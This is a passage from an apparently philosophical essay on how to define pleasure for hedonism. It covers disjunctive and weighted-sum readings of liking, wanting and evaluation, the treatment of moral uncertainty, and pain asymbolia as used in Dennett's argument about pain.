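| Ordinary enjoyment | Liking, wanting, evaluation, feeling | True | True | True | True |
| Craving without enjoyment | Wanting | True | False | Neither | False |
| Contentment without craving | Liking, evaluation, feeling | True | False | Neither | True |
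| Unfelt liking reaction | Liking | True | False | Neither | Neither |

The conjunctive reading, on which a state must have every component to count as pleasure, wrongly excludes contentment. The person in the garden feels good, and it would be strange to say she feels no pleasure because she craves nothing. A hedonist who adopted this reading would also have to say that her evening contained nothing good.

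When all four components are candidates, partial denotation is hardly more helpful. Like the conjunctive reading, it counts a state as pleasure only if the state has all four components, and like the disjunctive reading, it denies that a state is pleasure only if the state has none. States with some but not all of the components, including contentment, are indeterminate. Partial denotation does much better if wanting and evaluation are removed from the list, because it then gives the ordinary answer about enjoyment, craving and contentment. It leaves open only whether the unfelt reaction is pleasure, and ordinary speakers have no settled view about that.

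This is a plausible account of what people have been saying all along. It would mean that they spoke truly when they called the soup a pleasure, even though they hadn't chosen between two properties. But it has an awkward consequence for hedonism. Suppose conscious pleasantness is the only good thing. "Only pleasure is good in itself" is then true if "pleasure" refers to conscious feeling and false if it refers to liking, so by Field's rule the sentence is neither true nor false. Bentham's doctrine would not be true as he stated it, even though one precise version of it would be.

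Physicists say "rest mass" or "relativistic mass" when the difference matters, and hedonists could likewise say "felt pleasantness" or "liking". Partial denotation can explain what hedonists meant by "pleasure" before they knew about the difference, but not which of the two properties they should value now.

### Counting any of them

The disjunctive reading at least gives a definite answer in every case. Under it, the word applies to every state that people call a pleasure, and no candidate component is left out. This may appeal to a hedonist who doesn't know which component matters and would rather count unfelt reactions that turn out to be worthless than miss some that are valuable.

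Such caution is a reason to investigate every component, or perhaps to give each some weight until we know more, but not to think that every component is good. Similarly, a person who can't remember which of four keys opens her door should keep all four without concluding that they all open it.

The jade example also supports the disjunctive reading less than it seems to. Jadeite and nephrite have similar textures, so someone who buys a bracelet for its look and feel may be satisfied with either. Craving and enjoyment aren't similar in this way. If you paid for an enjoyable evening and spent it craving things that gave you no enjoyment, you would want your money back. Friends who say that the gambler "must get some pleasure out of it" are probably guessing that he enjoys the game, and they would take it back if they learned that he doesn't.

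A disjunctive category also supports few generalisations. If a chemist finds calcium in a piece of nephrite, she shouldn't expect to find it in the next piece of jade. The category still has some use, since someone who knows how jade looks and feels can predict how the next piece will look and feel. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book, LaPorte holds that a category is more natural the more it explains. By that standard, jade is somewhat natural, but a category containing both craving and enjoyment is less so. The mice with extra dopamine wanted sweet rewards more but didn't like them more. If "pleasure" meant either one, a scientist could report that dopamine gave the mice pleasure more often, and a reader couldn't tell whether wanting or liking had increased.

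For a hedonist, the biggest problem is that craving becomes good in itself. She could improve the gambler's life by making his urges more frequent, even if he never enjoyed a game again. If she also used a disjunctive reading of "suffering", the rats at the electrified rod would have pleasure and suffering at the same time. People can have mixed feelings, so this isn't a contradiction, but the rats' attraction to the rod doesn't seem to make up for any of the pain.

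The disjunctive reading also doesn't determine how much pleasure a mixed state contains. Suppose one person craves a dessert intensely and enjoys it slightly, while another craves it slightly and enjoys it intensely. Both have pleasure, but hedonists need to know who has more. The disjunctive reading allows them either to go by the strongest component, in which case the two people might have equal pleasure, or to add the components together, which requires weights.

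### Several ways of feeling good

A more restricted kind of disjunction avoids many of these problems. Labukt (2012), in *Hedonic Tone and the Heterogeneity of Pleasure*, defends the view that pleasures have a special felt quality, or hedonic tone. He thinks philosophers have been too quick to deny that all pleasures share a single such quality, because neither introspection nor science clearly rules it out. If they don't share one, he says, we should conclude that there are several hedonic tones, instead of defining pleasure by what people want or like. Perhaps the pleasure of a massage has one tone and the pleasure of a joke has another.

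This view doesn't count craving or unfelt reactions as pleasure, because every item on its list is a way of feeling good. Labukt suggests that nobody can name the items because many pleasures contain more than one tone, which would make the tones very hard to separate by introspection.

Hedonists may also benefit if there are several kinds of pleasure. If there is only one, eighty years of enjoying a warm bath should be as good as eighty years with the same amount of enjoyment from many activities, which seems wrong to many people. A hedonist who accepts several kinds can say that variety among them is good in itself. Labukt admits that this claim may be hard to justify, and it does seem to add something to hedonism, because a life with more variety needn't contain more of any tone. Its extra value would have to come from how its pleasures are arranged.

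The view has to explain what makes all these tones pleasures, given that they don't share a feeling. Labukt answers that they are all good in themselves, whether or not anyone wants or likes them. This gives the tones something in common, but it creates a problem for hedonists, who normally claim that a massage is good because it is pleasant. If being pleasant just means having one of the felt qualities that are good in themselves, that explanation is circular.

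Under Labukt's definition, the claim that only pleasure is good in itself would still have some content. It would imply that friendship and knowledge are not good in themselves, apart from how they feel. But the definition could also wrongly count some painful feelings as pleasures. Some people think that grief at a friend's funeral is good in itself, although it hurts. If they are right, and the grief is good because of how it feels, the definition makes it a pleasure.

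Nihilism raises another difficulty. Carlsmith pointed out that someone who thinks nothing matters can agree with everyone else about how a bath feels. But if goodness is what makes a feeling a pleasure, a consistent nihilist would have to deny that he was enjoying the bath. Labukt could reply that the nihilist is wrong about value, and that his bath is pleasant whatever he believes. In a note, Labukt also challenges people who think evolution produced the illusion that pain is bad. He says they can explain why such an illusion would spread once it existed, but not how a neutral feeling could come to seem as bad as an intense toothache does. This is a fair challenge, but it only defends the claim that pain is bad. It doesn't show that goodness is what makes a feeling a pleasure.

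The tones might instead be related as colours are. Red and blue look quite different, but they belong to a single range of qualities, and "colour" is not an arbitrary list. The philosopher Roger Crisp calls his view of pleasure monism, while Labukt calls it moderate pluralism, so monism and pluralism may be closer than they sound.

*The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends a related view, dimensionalism, which treats pleasure and pain as opposite sides of one dimension along which experiences vary. A waltz and a march can differ in almost everything you hear, but each has a tempo, and you can say which is faster. If pleasantness is like tempo, pleasures can feel very different and still each have some amount of it. Hedonists would then not need a disjunction. Dimensionalists still have to show that the dimension exists. The philosopher Alwood notes that defenders of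 a single felt quality often answer their critics by questioning how reliable introspection is, even though introspection is also a main source of support for their own view.

### Whether suffering needs something more

*Pleasure and suffering are not conceptual opposites* argues that the opposite of pleasure is unpleasantness, not suffering, and that suffering probably combines unpleasantness with desire. Desire here means motivational salience, the mechanism that pulls attention towards rewards and threats. The essay suggests that an unpleasant experience would be mild suffering at most if you could easily ignore it, its cause and anything that might relieve it. Intense pleasure that doesn't seize your attention is easier to imagine than intense suffering that doesn't.

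This amounts to a conjunctive reading of "suffering" alone. It seems more reasonable than a conjunctive reading of "pleasure", which implied that the contented person in the garden had none. The experiments that suppressed people's dopamine also give some evidence that pleasure can occur without desire. It is less certain that unpleasantness can occur without holding attention, at least for physical pain. If the two always occur together, the definition makes no practical difference.

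The grip is hard to define in terms of attention. A watch that beeps in a quiet room attracts your attention without making you want anything, and unpleasantness can push attention away, as when someone avoids thinking about an overdue bill. Brody, a philosopher whom the essay's author discusses in the comments, offers a more exact definition. He says someone suffers when she has an unpleasant experience that she minds, meaning that she wants it, at the time, not to be occurring. This resembles Heathwood's account of sensory pleasure, but Heathwood uses desire to explain what pleasantness is, whereas Brody adds desire to unpleasantness. The author has some sympathy with Brody's definition but wonders how the desire works. Someone who meets a bear wants to get away from the bear, and it isn't obvious that the brain has a separate mechanism for wanting to get away from the fear.

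For hedonists, it matters whether the bad thing is suffering in this sense or unpleasantness. Suppose a patient with toothache becomes so absorbed in a film that the pain no longer holds her attention, but it remains just as unpleasant. The film has helped her as much as an anaesthetic would if only suffering is bad, but not at all if unpleasantness is bad. Real films probably also make toothache less unpleasant, so the case is hard to judge from experience.

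The second answer fits the arguments for hedonism better. People seem to learn from a toothache that it feels bad, whether it is a slight ache they can ignore or a severe one they can't. Being unable to think about anything else is often a terrible part of severe pain, but it is itself unpleasant, so a hedonist can count it as bad without saying that pain must include it to be bad. She could then use "suffering" only for the severe cases and say that only unpleasantness is bad in itself.

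If she insists that the grip is a separate part of what makes suffering bad, she has two intensities to measure. One pain might be extremely unpleasant but fairly easy to ignore, and another less unpleasant but impossible to ignore. To say which is worse, or whether an hour of joy would outweigh either, she would need a rule for combining the two intensities into one amount.

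## Several ratings combined into one score: weighted aggregation

The simplest rule of this kind is a weighted sum, in which each component is weighted by how much it matters. A hedonist could use such a sum for pleasure as well as suffering, with liking, wanting and evaluation each contributing to the total. The sum would give her a definite amount of pleasure for every mixed state, which the disjunctive reading didn't. Some psychologists think people's minds do something similar.

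### Five micro-valences and one macro-valence

In *Levels of Valence*, Shuman, Sander and Scherer (2013) distinguish two levels. A micro-valence is a person's evaluation of a situation in one respect. The five they describe are how pleasant the situation is, whether it helps her reach her goals (goal conduciveness), how much power she has over it, how well it fits her idea of herself, and how morally good it is. Macro-valence is a single overall value, from negative to positive, that she uses to choose. It can combine the micro-valences. In their example, Alex is reading Facebook at work, which is fun and good for keeping up with friends but bad for getting work done and seemingly morally bad. To decide whether to do it again tomorrow, Alex needs one overall value for reading Facebook and another for working.

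The evidence for separate micro-valences includes mixed feelings and a finding that people sometimes try harder to get consumer goods they like less. The evidence for macro-valence comes partly from choices. Cabanac had people walk on a treadmill and rate the discomfort in their chests and legs. In another session they could adjust the speed for a given slope, or the slope for a given speed, and their choices reflected the sum of the two ratings. He could also predict how long people would hold a painful position by adding up their pain and the money they earned.

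These results support hedonism less than they seem to. Aching legs and a tight chest are both unpleasant, so people on the treadmill were combining two unpleasant feelings, rather than combining liking with wanting. Money and pain are different kinds of thing, but someone who holds the position longer for more money may find it just as painful, so the result of trading one for the other isn't an amount of pleasure.

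A study of daily life by Kuppens and colleagues is more relevant, because it asked people how they felt. People evaluated whether events suited their motives, how well they could cope and what they expected to happen, and these evaluations predicted how pleasant they felt later. But the strength of this link varied greatly between people, and how they felt also predicted their later evaluations.

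Gentsch, Beermann and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Unfolding of Micro-valences in Facial Expression*, looked for signs of two of the micro-valences in people's faces. They analysed data from 37 students who saw faces, heard voices and smelled odours, some pleasant and some unpleasant, while electrodes recorded muscle activity in their cheeks and brows. The students guessed whether each item went with an introvert or an extravert, then learned whether they were right. Each right guess supposedly earned them a small bonus. Cheek activity differed between pleasant and unpleasant items at about 0.9 to 1 second after they appeared. It also differed between right and wrong guesses, from 1.1 seconds after the feedback until the recording ended at 1.6 seconds. Brow activity showed only weak trends.

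Gentsch and colleagues conclude that people evaluate pleasantness before goal conduciveness. But they could compare the timings only informally, because they manipulated pleasantness and goal conduciveness in different ways, and learning that you are right is probably pleasant too. The students' muscles also responded more to the feedback than to the faces, voices and smells. The researchers suggest that the task led students to give the feedback more weight. If so, the weights depend on what a person is trying to do.

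Even if this framework is right, its five micro-valences differ from the hedonist's list of liking, wanting and evaluation. Pleasantness corresponds roughly to liking, but goal conduciveness isn't wanting, since an addict can crave a drug that he knows will ruin his plans. All five are results of evaluation, and none is incentive salience. So the framework supports the idea that people combine several evaluations into one value, but it isn't evidence for any particular sum of liking, wanting and evaluation.

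Man and Cunningham (2019), in *Multiple scales of valence processing in the brain*, argue that valence is already present in the things an animal encounters and in the brain circuits that respond to them. On their account, conscious experience is a compressed version of this processing. Compression loses detail, just as you can't work out from a student's average grade which exams went badly. Shuman and colleagues likewise note that many combinations of micro-valences can produce the same macro-valence. If conscious pleasantness is a summary of liking, wanting and evaluation, a hedonist who added it to them would count them twice.

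### Scoring a concert and a video game

Without conscious feeling, the proposal is

*V* = *w*₁ × liking + *w*₂ × wanting + *w*₃ × evaluation,

where *V* is the amount of pleasure and *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are the weights. Suppose someone can spend the evening in one of two ways. Outcome A is a concert that her sister talked her into. She likes it a lot (8 points) but feels little pull towards it (2), and her evaluation of it is 4. Outcome B is a video game that she finds hard to put down. She likes it less (4), but its pull is strong (9), and her evaluation of it is 5.

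| Weights for liking, wanting, evaluation | Units of wanting | Concert (A) | Video game (B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | Original | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | Original | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | Five times finer | 7.4 | 8.3 |

The game scores higher under equal weights, but the concert scores higher when liking gets more weight. The last row uses units five times finer for wanting, so the scores of 2 and 9 become 10 and 45. This puts the game ahead again, although nothing about either evening has changed.

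This happens because weights work like exchange rates. With weights of 0.7 and 0.1, one point of liking is worth seven points of wanting. If each point of wanting shrinks to a fifth and the weights stay the same, one point of liking is worth only 1.4 of the original points. To keep the original rate, the hedonist has to reduce the weight of wanting to 0.02. So a weight of 0.1 has no definite meaning until she has fixed the scales. Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, prove the general version for measures that combine things like income and health. In a weighted sum, the rate at which one thing can make up for another depends on both the weights and the scales.

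A common solution is to rescale each component so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1. The UK's Government Analysis Function, in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), calls this a local scale because the options themselves set its limits. With the weights that emphasise liking, the concert now scores 0.7 and the game 0.3. But suppose we add a third option, a reunion with an old friend, which matches the concert on wanting and evaluation but has a liking score of 20. The concert's rescaled liking drops from 1 to 0.25, and its total drops to 0.18. The game still scores 0.3, so it overtakes the concert, but it would be strange if adding a reunion to the options could make the game more pleasant than the concert.

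A global scale avoids this by setting the limits independently of the options. For example, 1 on the liking scale could stand for the most intense liking a person can have, and 1 on the craving scale for the most intense craving. The weights would then have to reflect how these two extremes compare, and measuring each of them doesn't determine that.

The choice of scale also affects where zero falls, and hedonists need that zero to be meaningful. Adding ten to every wanting score can't change which evening is better, but it can turn a negative total into a positive one.

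Adding the components at all is also a problem because, as the Government Analysis Function's guide warns about such methods, a good score on one criterion can make up for a poor score on another. With the same weights and the original units, a gambler with ten points of craving and none of liking or evaluation gets a total of 1.0. Enough craving could outweigh any amount of enjoyment, which is dangerous if a powerful machine is maximising the total.

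Decancq and Lugo describe an alternative that raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Joyless craving then scores zero because its liking is zero, but a contented evening in the garden also scores zero because it involves no craving. The product therefore has the main fault of the conjunctive reading, just as the sum has that of the disjunctive reading. There is also no obvious way to apply the product to negative scores, so it doesn't cover suffering.

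A hedonist could instead add a bonus for wanting that grows with liking, so that craving counts only when a person enjoys what they get. This gives sensible answers about both the gambler and the garden. But liking then determines whether anything else counts, and it's doubtful that the bonus is needed. For example, hunger makes soup more enjoyable, but the higher liking score already reflects this.

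### Where the weights could come from

The choice of weights can greatly change the result. Decancq and Lugo cite a study that ranked 329 American metropolitan areas on climate, health, security and other factors. Depending on the weights, any of 134 areas could come first. A hedonist therefore needs a reason for her choice of weights.

She might take the weights from the brain, by finding which ones best predict a person's macro-valence from their liking, wanting and evaluation. This assumes that the brain computes a weighted sum. Shuman and colleagues list several other possibilities. People might count every micro-valence equally, or rely on just one. They might choose whatever is best in the most important respect and consider the next respect only to break ties, in which case there would be no weights to find. Even if the brain uses weights, they may vary with personality and culture,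 and negative evaluations usually count for more than positive ones.

What the weights mean also depends on what macro-valence is. Dolega argues in *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?* that the brain's common scale represents value for choice. If so, the weights would show what leads people to choose things, not what pleases them. If macro-valence is instead a feeling of pleasantness, the hedonist has already found a single property to call pleasure, and the weights only describe its causes. Similarly, you can predict a room's temperature from the sunshine and the radiator setting, but the temperature isn't the sum of the two.

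Decancq and Lugo raise a more general objection to taking weights from data, which goes back to David Hume. Facts about how things are don't by themselves show how they ought to be. Evolution may have given the brain a strong response to wanting because this helped animals survive, but that would give a hedonist no reason to value wanting.

Researchers could also derive the weights from people's own trade-offs, for example by asking how much enjoyment they would give up for a stronger sense that an experience is good for them. Danielson notes in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* that people often struggle to state exact trade-offs, and he surveys ways of producing plausible weights from more limited information.

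A bigger problem for the hedonist is that this method would move her towards a preference theory. A monk might decide that enjoyment is unimportant and be willing to give up any amount of it for a little more of something he judges to be good. If his trade-offs set the weights, the weight of liking falls almost to zero. His soup tastes as good as ever, but according to the formula it now gives him hardly any pleasure. That is absurd if *V* measures pleasure, though it makes sense if *V* measures how far he gets what he prefers. And if preferences are what matter, it's unclear why the trade-offs should cover only liking, wanting and evaluation, and not friendship or knowledge as well.

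A hedonist could reply that trade-offs are only evidence about pleasure, and she might ask people which evening is more pleasant instead of which they prefer. But if people can answer reliably, they are already judging a single property, and the formula again only predicts it. Decancq and Lugo also discuss a method that infers weights from how happy people are overall. Governments may find it useful, but a hedonist who used it to define pleasure would need to know how much pleasure people had before she could calculate the weights.

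Finally, she could defend the weights by ethical argument. According to Decancq and Lugo, anyone who does this has to say whose values the weights express, because people disagree about what makes a life good. This approach risks paternalism, since some people's lives will be scored by values they don't share.

Hedonists face a further problem if they use ethical argument to set the weights. To justify a positive weight for wanting, they would have to argue that wanting is at least slightly good in itself. If liking, wanting and evaluation each add value independently, there seem to be three good things, and calling their sum "pleasure" doesn't turn them into one. Hedonists might reply that only the combination is good, but the formula gives each component value even when the others are absent. The gambler's urges don't seem to make his life any better, so wanting should probably get a weight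 of zero. A positive weight for evaluation is also hard to justify, since a representation of something good need not be good itself. This leaves the hedonist with liking, and perhaps only with liking that someone feels.

Measures with partly arbitrary weights can still be useful. The Human Development Index, for example, combines income, health and education into one score for each country. *Optimizing Data-driven Weights In Multidimensional Indexes* (2025) criticises such indices for losing information and using arbitrary weights. A government can tolerate these faults if the index helps it compare countries. But hedonists claim that pleasure is good in itself, and nobody thinks that about a high score on the index.

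People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree about particular cases. Decancq and Lugo suggest using a range of weights and ranking two options only if every set of weights in the range puts them in the same order. With the original scales, the concert scores higher than the game for anyone who gives liking at least half of the total weight and wanting less than a quarter. Other pairs of evenings would remain unranked. This is a sensible way to make decisions, but it doesn't define pleasure.

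### Being unsure which component matters

Weights can also express uncertainty. Suppose a hedonist thinks that pleasure is just one of the components but doesn't know which. She is 70% confident that it is liking, 10% that it is wanting and 20% that it is evaluation. The arithmetic again gives 6.6 for the concert and 4.7 for the game, but these totals are no longer amounts of pleasure, just as a doctor who is 70% confident that a patient has pneumonia doesn't think the patient has 70% of it. As the hedonist learns more, her confidence should concentrate on one component. We would have no reason to expect this if the weights described what pleasure is made of.

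In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend maximising expected choiceworthiness as a rule for such situations. An option's choiceworthiness, according to a theory, is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it. You multiply each option's choiceworthiness on each theory by your confidence in that theory, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. People often handle uncertainty about facts this way, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that we should handle uncertainty about values the same way. In one of their examples, Sophie is unsure whether chickens count as persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person, and it would be odd if what she should eat depended on which it was. A hedonist's doubts about unfelt liking can also be partly scientific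 and partly ethical.

Following whichever theory you think most likely makes your choices depend on how you count theories. Suppose a hedonist is 60% confident in the liking theory and 40% confident in the evaluation theory, so she follows the liking theory. She then notices that it has two slightly different versions. She is 30% confident in each, and they agree about the choice she is facing. The evaluation theory is now the one she thinks most likely, so she has to change her choice, although she has learned nothing relevant to it.

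Following the most likely theory also ignores how much is at stake. Charlie, another character in *Moral Uncertainty*, firmly believes in hedonism but thinks friendship and achievement might be good in themselves. He could enter a machine that would give him a life slightly more pleasant than his own but entirely fictional. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think he should refuse, even if hedonism is true, because he would risk a lot for a small gain. Similarly, a hedonist who slightly favours liking over conscious feeling shouldn't give up a lot of felt pleasantness for a small increase in liking.

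The philosopher Brian Weatherson doubts that people should hedge like this about their own good. He describes Bob, who could stop at an art gallery on his way home. Bob knows that the art is beautiful but won't move him, and he thinks it's possible, though unlikely, that appreciating beauty is good for him anyway. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake if he goes straight home. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer that Bob could be doing something more enjoyable with the time. They think that if two routes home took equal time and effort, he should take the one that passed great architecture.

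### Comparing value across theories

The rule requires comparisons between theories, so the problem of scales returns. If only liking matters, the concert is better by four points. If only wanting matters, the game is better by seven. But a point on one theory need not be worth as much as a point on the other. A hedonist can use either theory to decide which gambles to take, such as whether to choose a guaranteed mild pleasure over an even chance of an intense one. Multiplying all of a theory's numbers by five wouldn't change which gambles she should take under it, so those choices don't fix the size of the theory's unit.

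MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think this argument proves too much, because some comparisons between theories are clear. If two versions of utilitarianism agree about humans but only one also counts animals, it's natural to think that saving a human life matters equally on both. The same reasoning works for a hedonist who is 90% confident that only felt liking matters and 10% confident that all liking does. Felt liking is worth the same on both views, so she can give unfelt liking a tenth of the weight she gives felt liking. This reasoning doesn't help her compare liking with wanting, since a theory that values only liking and one that values only wanting have no value in common.

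Small probabilities can still lead to surprising conclusions. If a brain produced twenty times as much unfelt liking as felt liking, the unfelt liking would have to count twice as much in total for this hedonist. Critics call this swamping. The philosopher Brian Hedden gives an example that compares total happiness with average happiness, treating a unit of each as equally valuable. The rule then recommends increasing the population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness, unless you are more than 99.9999999916% confident that the average is what matters.

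One way to prevent swamping is to rescale the theories so that each has equal influence, for example by giving their values the same spread. But then a hedonist who began to count unfelt liking would have to conclude that felt liking mattered less than she had thought, which doesn't follow. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord therefore use such rescaling only when two theories can't be compared. Even then, Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, methods that avoid comparing value between theories can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person takes seriously.

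The hedonist might also give some probability to the view that "pleasure" refers to nothing real. If she infers that no outcome would then be better than any other, that view gives her no reason to prefer either the concert or the game, and her choice still depends on her other theories.

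## Patients who report pain but do not mind it: error theory and elimination

If an error theory about pleasure is true, people are always wrong when they say they are enjoying a bath, just as people were always wrong when they called a neighbour a witch. The best-known argument that leads towards such a theory is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument about pain, which relies partly on patients who say they are in pain but don't mind it.

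### Pain that doesn't bother the patient

In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a patient who seemed to feel pain but was indifferent to it, a condition they called pain asymbolia. *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988) describes six people who developed it after damage to one side of the brain, the left in four cases and the right in two. Five had had strokes and one had bleeding from an injury. The damage always included the insula. The patients didn't pull away from painful stimuli anywhere on their bodies, and didn't react normally to threatening gestures. Five also ignored spoken threats. The patients seemed unconcerned about their lack of reaction and unable to learn to protect themselves.

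Griffith and Kind (2023), in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*, describe the tests, which included heat, pinpricks, hard squeezes of the Achilles tendon and needles moving towards the eyes. Some patients laughed, and none got angry with the examiners. The researchers also measured when a stimulus became painful and then intolerable for three of the patients. They first called it painful at an average of 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. The gap between painful and intolerable was over 600% greater in the patients. So they seemed to recognise pain at a fairly normal level but could tolerate far more of it, though three patients are too few for a precise comparison.

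The philosopher Nikola Grahek argued that people with asymbolia feel real pain that has lost its unpleasantness. Griffith and Kind think the patients' reports are too inconsistent to show this. One of Schilder and Stengel's patients said that a prick hurt, but that she didn't know what it really was and that maybe her heart hurt. In a 1948 report, two patients kept denying that a pin hurt even when it drew blood. Many people with asymbolia also have trouble understanding language, so it's hard to know what they mean by "hurts".

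Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, agree that the cases are rare and ambiguous, but point out that some patients have no language problems and do call their experiences pain. They suggest that the few who never do may be unable to feel pain, and so were misdiagnosed with asymbolia. That may be right, but if researchers exclude everyone who denies being in pain, it's no surprise that the remaining patients report it.

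Unlike Grahek, Colin Klein argues in *What pain asymbolia really shows* that the patients are indifferent to pain because they have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. Klein and Duval (2023), in *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?*, mention reports that people with asymbolia are also indifferent to loud noises and oncoming trucks. Klein's explanation accounts for why the patients ignored threatening gestures, which caused them no pain.

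Reports from people on morphine are much more common. In *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1978) says that aspirin removes or weakens pain, but that people who take morphine once they are already in pain commonly report that the pain is as intense as ever and that they no longer mind it. If they take morphine beforehand, they say they feel no pain. People who have had a lobotomy, in which surgeons cut connections in the frontal lobes, also report intense pain that doesn't bother them. Dennett doesn't say how many patients reported any of this. Duval and Klein add that the morphine reports come from people who are extremely high, so they may not be describing their experiences accurately.

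Hypnosis can also separate the unpleasantness of pain from its intensity, without brain damage or drugs. In *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex*, Rainville and colleagues (1997) used hypnotic suggestions to change how unpleasant painful stimuli were without changing how intense they seemed. Activity changed in the anterior cingulate cortex but not in the primary somatosensory cortex, an area that processes touch. In a follow-up experiment, described on the International Association for the Study of Pain's history page, suggestions about intensity did change activity in the somatosensory area.

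Hypnotised people may just say what the suggestions lead them to say, but the different brain changes make this less likely to be the whole explanation. The brain areas responsible for unpleasantness are less certain. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (2016) describes someone who was still emotionally aware of pain after losing much of the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides. Unpleasantness therefore can't depend entirely on those areas, even if they normally contribute to it.

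### How Dennett gets to "no one ever feels pain"

Dennett's essay *Why You Can't Make a Computer that Feels Pain* uses these cases to argue that ordinary beliefs about pain contradict each other. Many people think that if you believe you are in pain, you are. Many also think that pain is always awful. Together, these beliefs imply that anyone who believes she is in pain is undergoing something awful. But patients on morphine seem to believe they are in pain while undergoing nothing awful, so at least one of the two beliefs must be false.

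Someone could defend both beliefs by saying that the patients don't really believe they are in pain. Perhaps nobody who understands what pain is could believe she was in pain without finding it awful. But the patients presumably understood the word "pain" before they took morphine, and Dennett knows of no evidence that the drug makes people forget what words mean. The defence also has the strange result that if a dentist asked whether you were in pain, you'd have to answer that you were if you believed you were, but that you couldn't be sure whether you believed it.

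Dennett finds another contradiction in how people talk about nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. One textbook says it makes patients "insensible to pain", as if the pain were there but they didn't notice it. The same book classes the gas as an analgesic, a drug that prevents pain. Both descriptions sound normal, but only the first allows for pain that nobody feels.

If a true theory of pain had to agree with all these beliefs, there could be no such theory, because no state could fit them all. No robot could then feel pain by being built to match a true theory, but by the same reasoning no human has ever been in pain. Dennett calls this conclusion outrageous and rejects it. He recommends giving up the idea that pain has essential features and using "pain" to refer to whatever states brain scientists find, if any, that normally produce all of pain's normal effects.

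Dennett's argument shows at most that some common beliefs about pain are false. The word "pain" could still refer to something, just as "the sun" did when people believed that the sun went round the earth. David Lewis likewise allowed that a state can deserve its name without fitting everything people believe about it. Duval and Klein suggest that pain may be a kind in Richard Boyd's sense, a cluster of properties that usually occur together. A pain might then still be a pain without its usual unpleasantness, as someone who has lost her kidneys and is on dialysis is still human.

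### Whether unpleasantness can also come apart

These patients pose less of a problem for hedonists than for most people. If only unpleasantness is bad in itself, a pain that doesn't bother the patient isn't bad in itself, even if he still calls it pain, and the morphine has worked. Asymbolia is still dangerous, since someone who doesn't pull his hand out of scalding water will injure it. But a hedonist can say that the injury is bad only because of its consequences.

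Dennett's argument also doesn't transfer easily to pleasure. "Pain" refers to a type of bodily sensation as well as to its unpleasantness, so when only the sensation is left, people can reasonably disagree about whether to call it pain. "Pleasure" doesn't name a sensation in the same way. After someone has eaten half a box of chocolates, the next one may taste just as sweet but no longer be pleasant, and nobody would say that eating it was an intense pleasure that the person didn't enjoy.

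But perhaps unpleasantness itself has two parts, how bad something feels and how much the person minds it. *When Pain Isn't Painful*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, considers whether asymbolia patients' pain might still be unpleasant, while their brain damage has removed the normal desire not to have unpleasant experiences. The article objects that the patients talk as if their pain isn't unpleasant at all, rather than as if they've stopped caring that it is.

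One of Dennett's examples suggests how hard it would be to tell whether someone feels less pain or just minds it less. Suppose someone has a treatment to help him tolerate the dentist's drill. Afterwards he might say that the drilling is as painful as ever but easy to stand, or that it hurts less. Dennett doesn't think he could show which was right by comparing the drilling with his memory of earlier visits. The brain could provide indirect evidence. For example, if the processes that usually vary with reported intensity were unchanged but had smaller effects on his goals and memory, that would support the claim that the pain was as intense as before.

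The same doubt arises if he says that the drilling is as unpleasant as ever but he minds it less. The hypnosis experiment doesn't settle this, because someone who rates a stimulus as less unpleasant could mean that it feels less bad, that she minds it less, or both. Defining suffering as an unpleasant experience that the person minds is redundant unless people can have unpleasant experiences they don't mind.

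A few patients describe experiences that might be examples. Klein and Duval quote one of the French psychologist Pierre Janet's patients, who felt detached from the world, a condition now called depersonalisation. The patient said a pain made the arm feel like withdrawing but "did not reach the soul", and wasn't sure whether to call it suffering. *Pain behavior without pain sensation* (Hagiwara, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues, 2020) describes four people with epilepsy who behaved during seizures as if in pain but reported none. Their cases are roughly the opposite of asymbolia, but they separate behaviour from reported sensation and don't show whether anything felt bad to the patients.

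None of this clearly shows that a feeling can be fully unpleasant without the person minding it. If it can, hedonists will have to decide whether the unpleasant feeling or the minding is bad, and the arguments from introspection favour the feeling. Even then, we would have no reason to think unpleasantness was unreal, just as water is real even though it can be split into hydrogen and oxygen.

### Three conclusions that people confuse

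Someone who learns that valence has several components might conclude that pleasure does not exist, that pleasure is several real things, or that people should stop using the word. None of these conclusions follows from the others. Nobody has ever been a witch, but we still need the word to write about witch trials. Jade is two real minerals, and jewellers still sell both as jade.

Ramsey (2021), in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, objects to grouping eliminative materialism with proposals to break up a category, which he calls category dissolution. Eliminative materialism is the claim that certain mental states people ordinarily believe in, such as beliefs and desires, don't exist. Many philosophers think Edouard Machery, Paul Griffiths and Valerie Hardcastle defend similar views about concepts, emotions and pain, but Ramsey thinks they are proposing category dissolution. He finds it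 ironic that they object to classifying different things together and then classify their own view with eliminative materialism.

The evidence about valence supports category dissolution at most. Experimenters changed either liking or wanting, measured the other, and found that the two can separate, so they can hardly conclude that neither exists. Nothing in these experiments suggests that people who report enjoying their food feel nothing pleasant.

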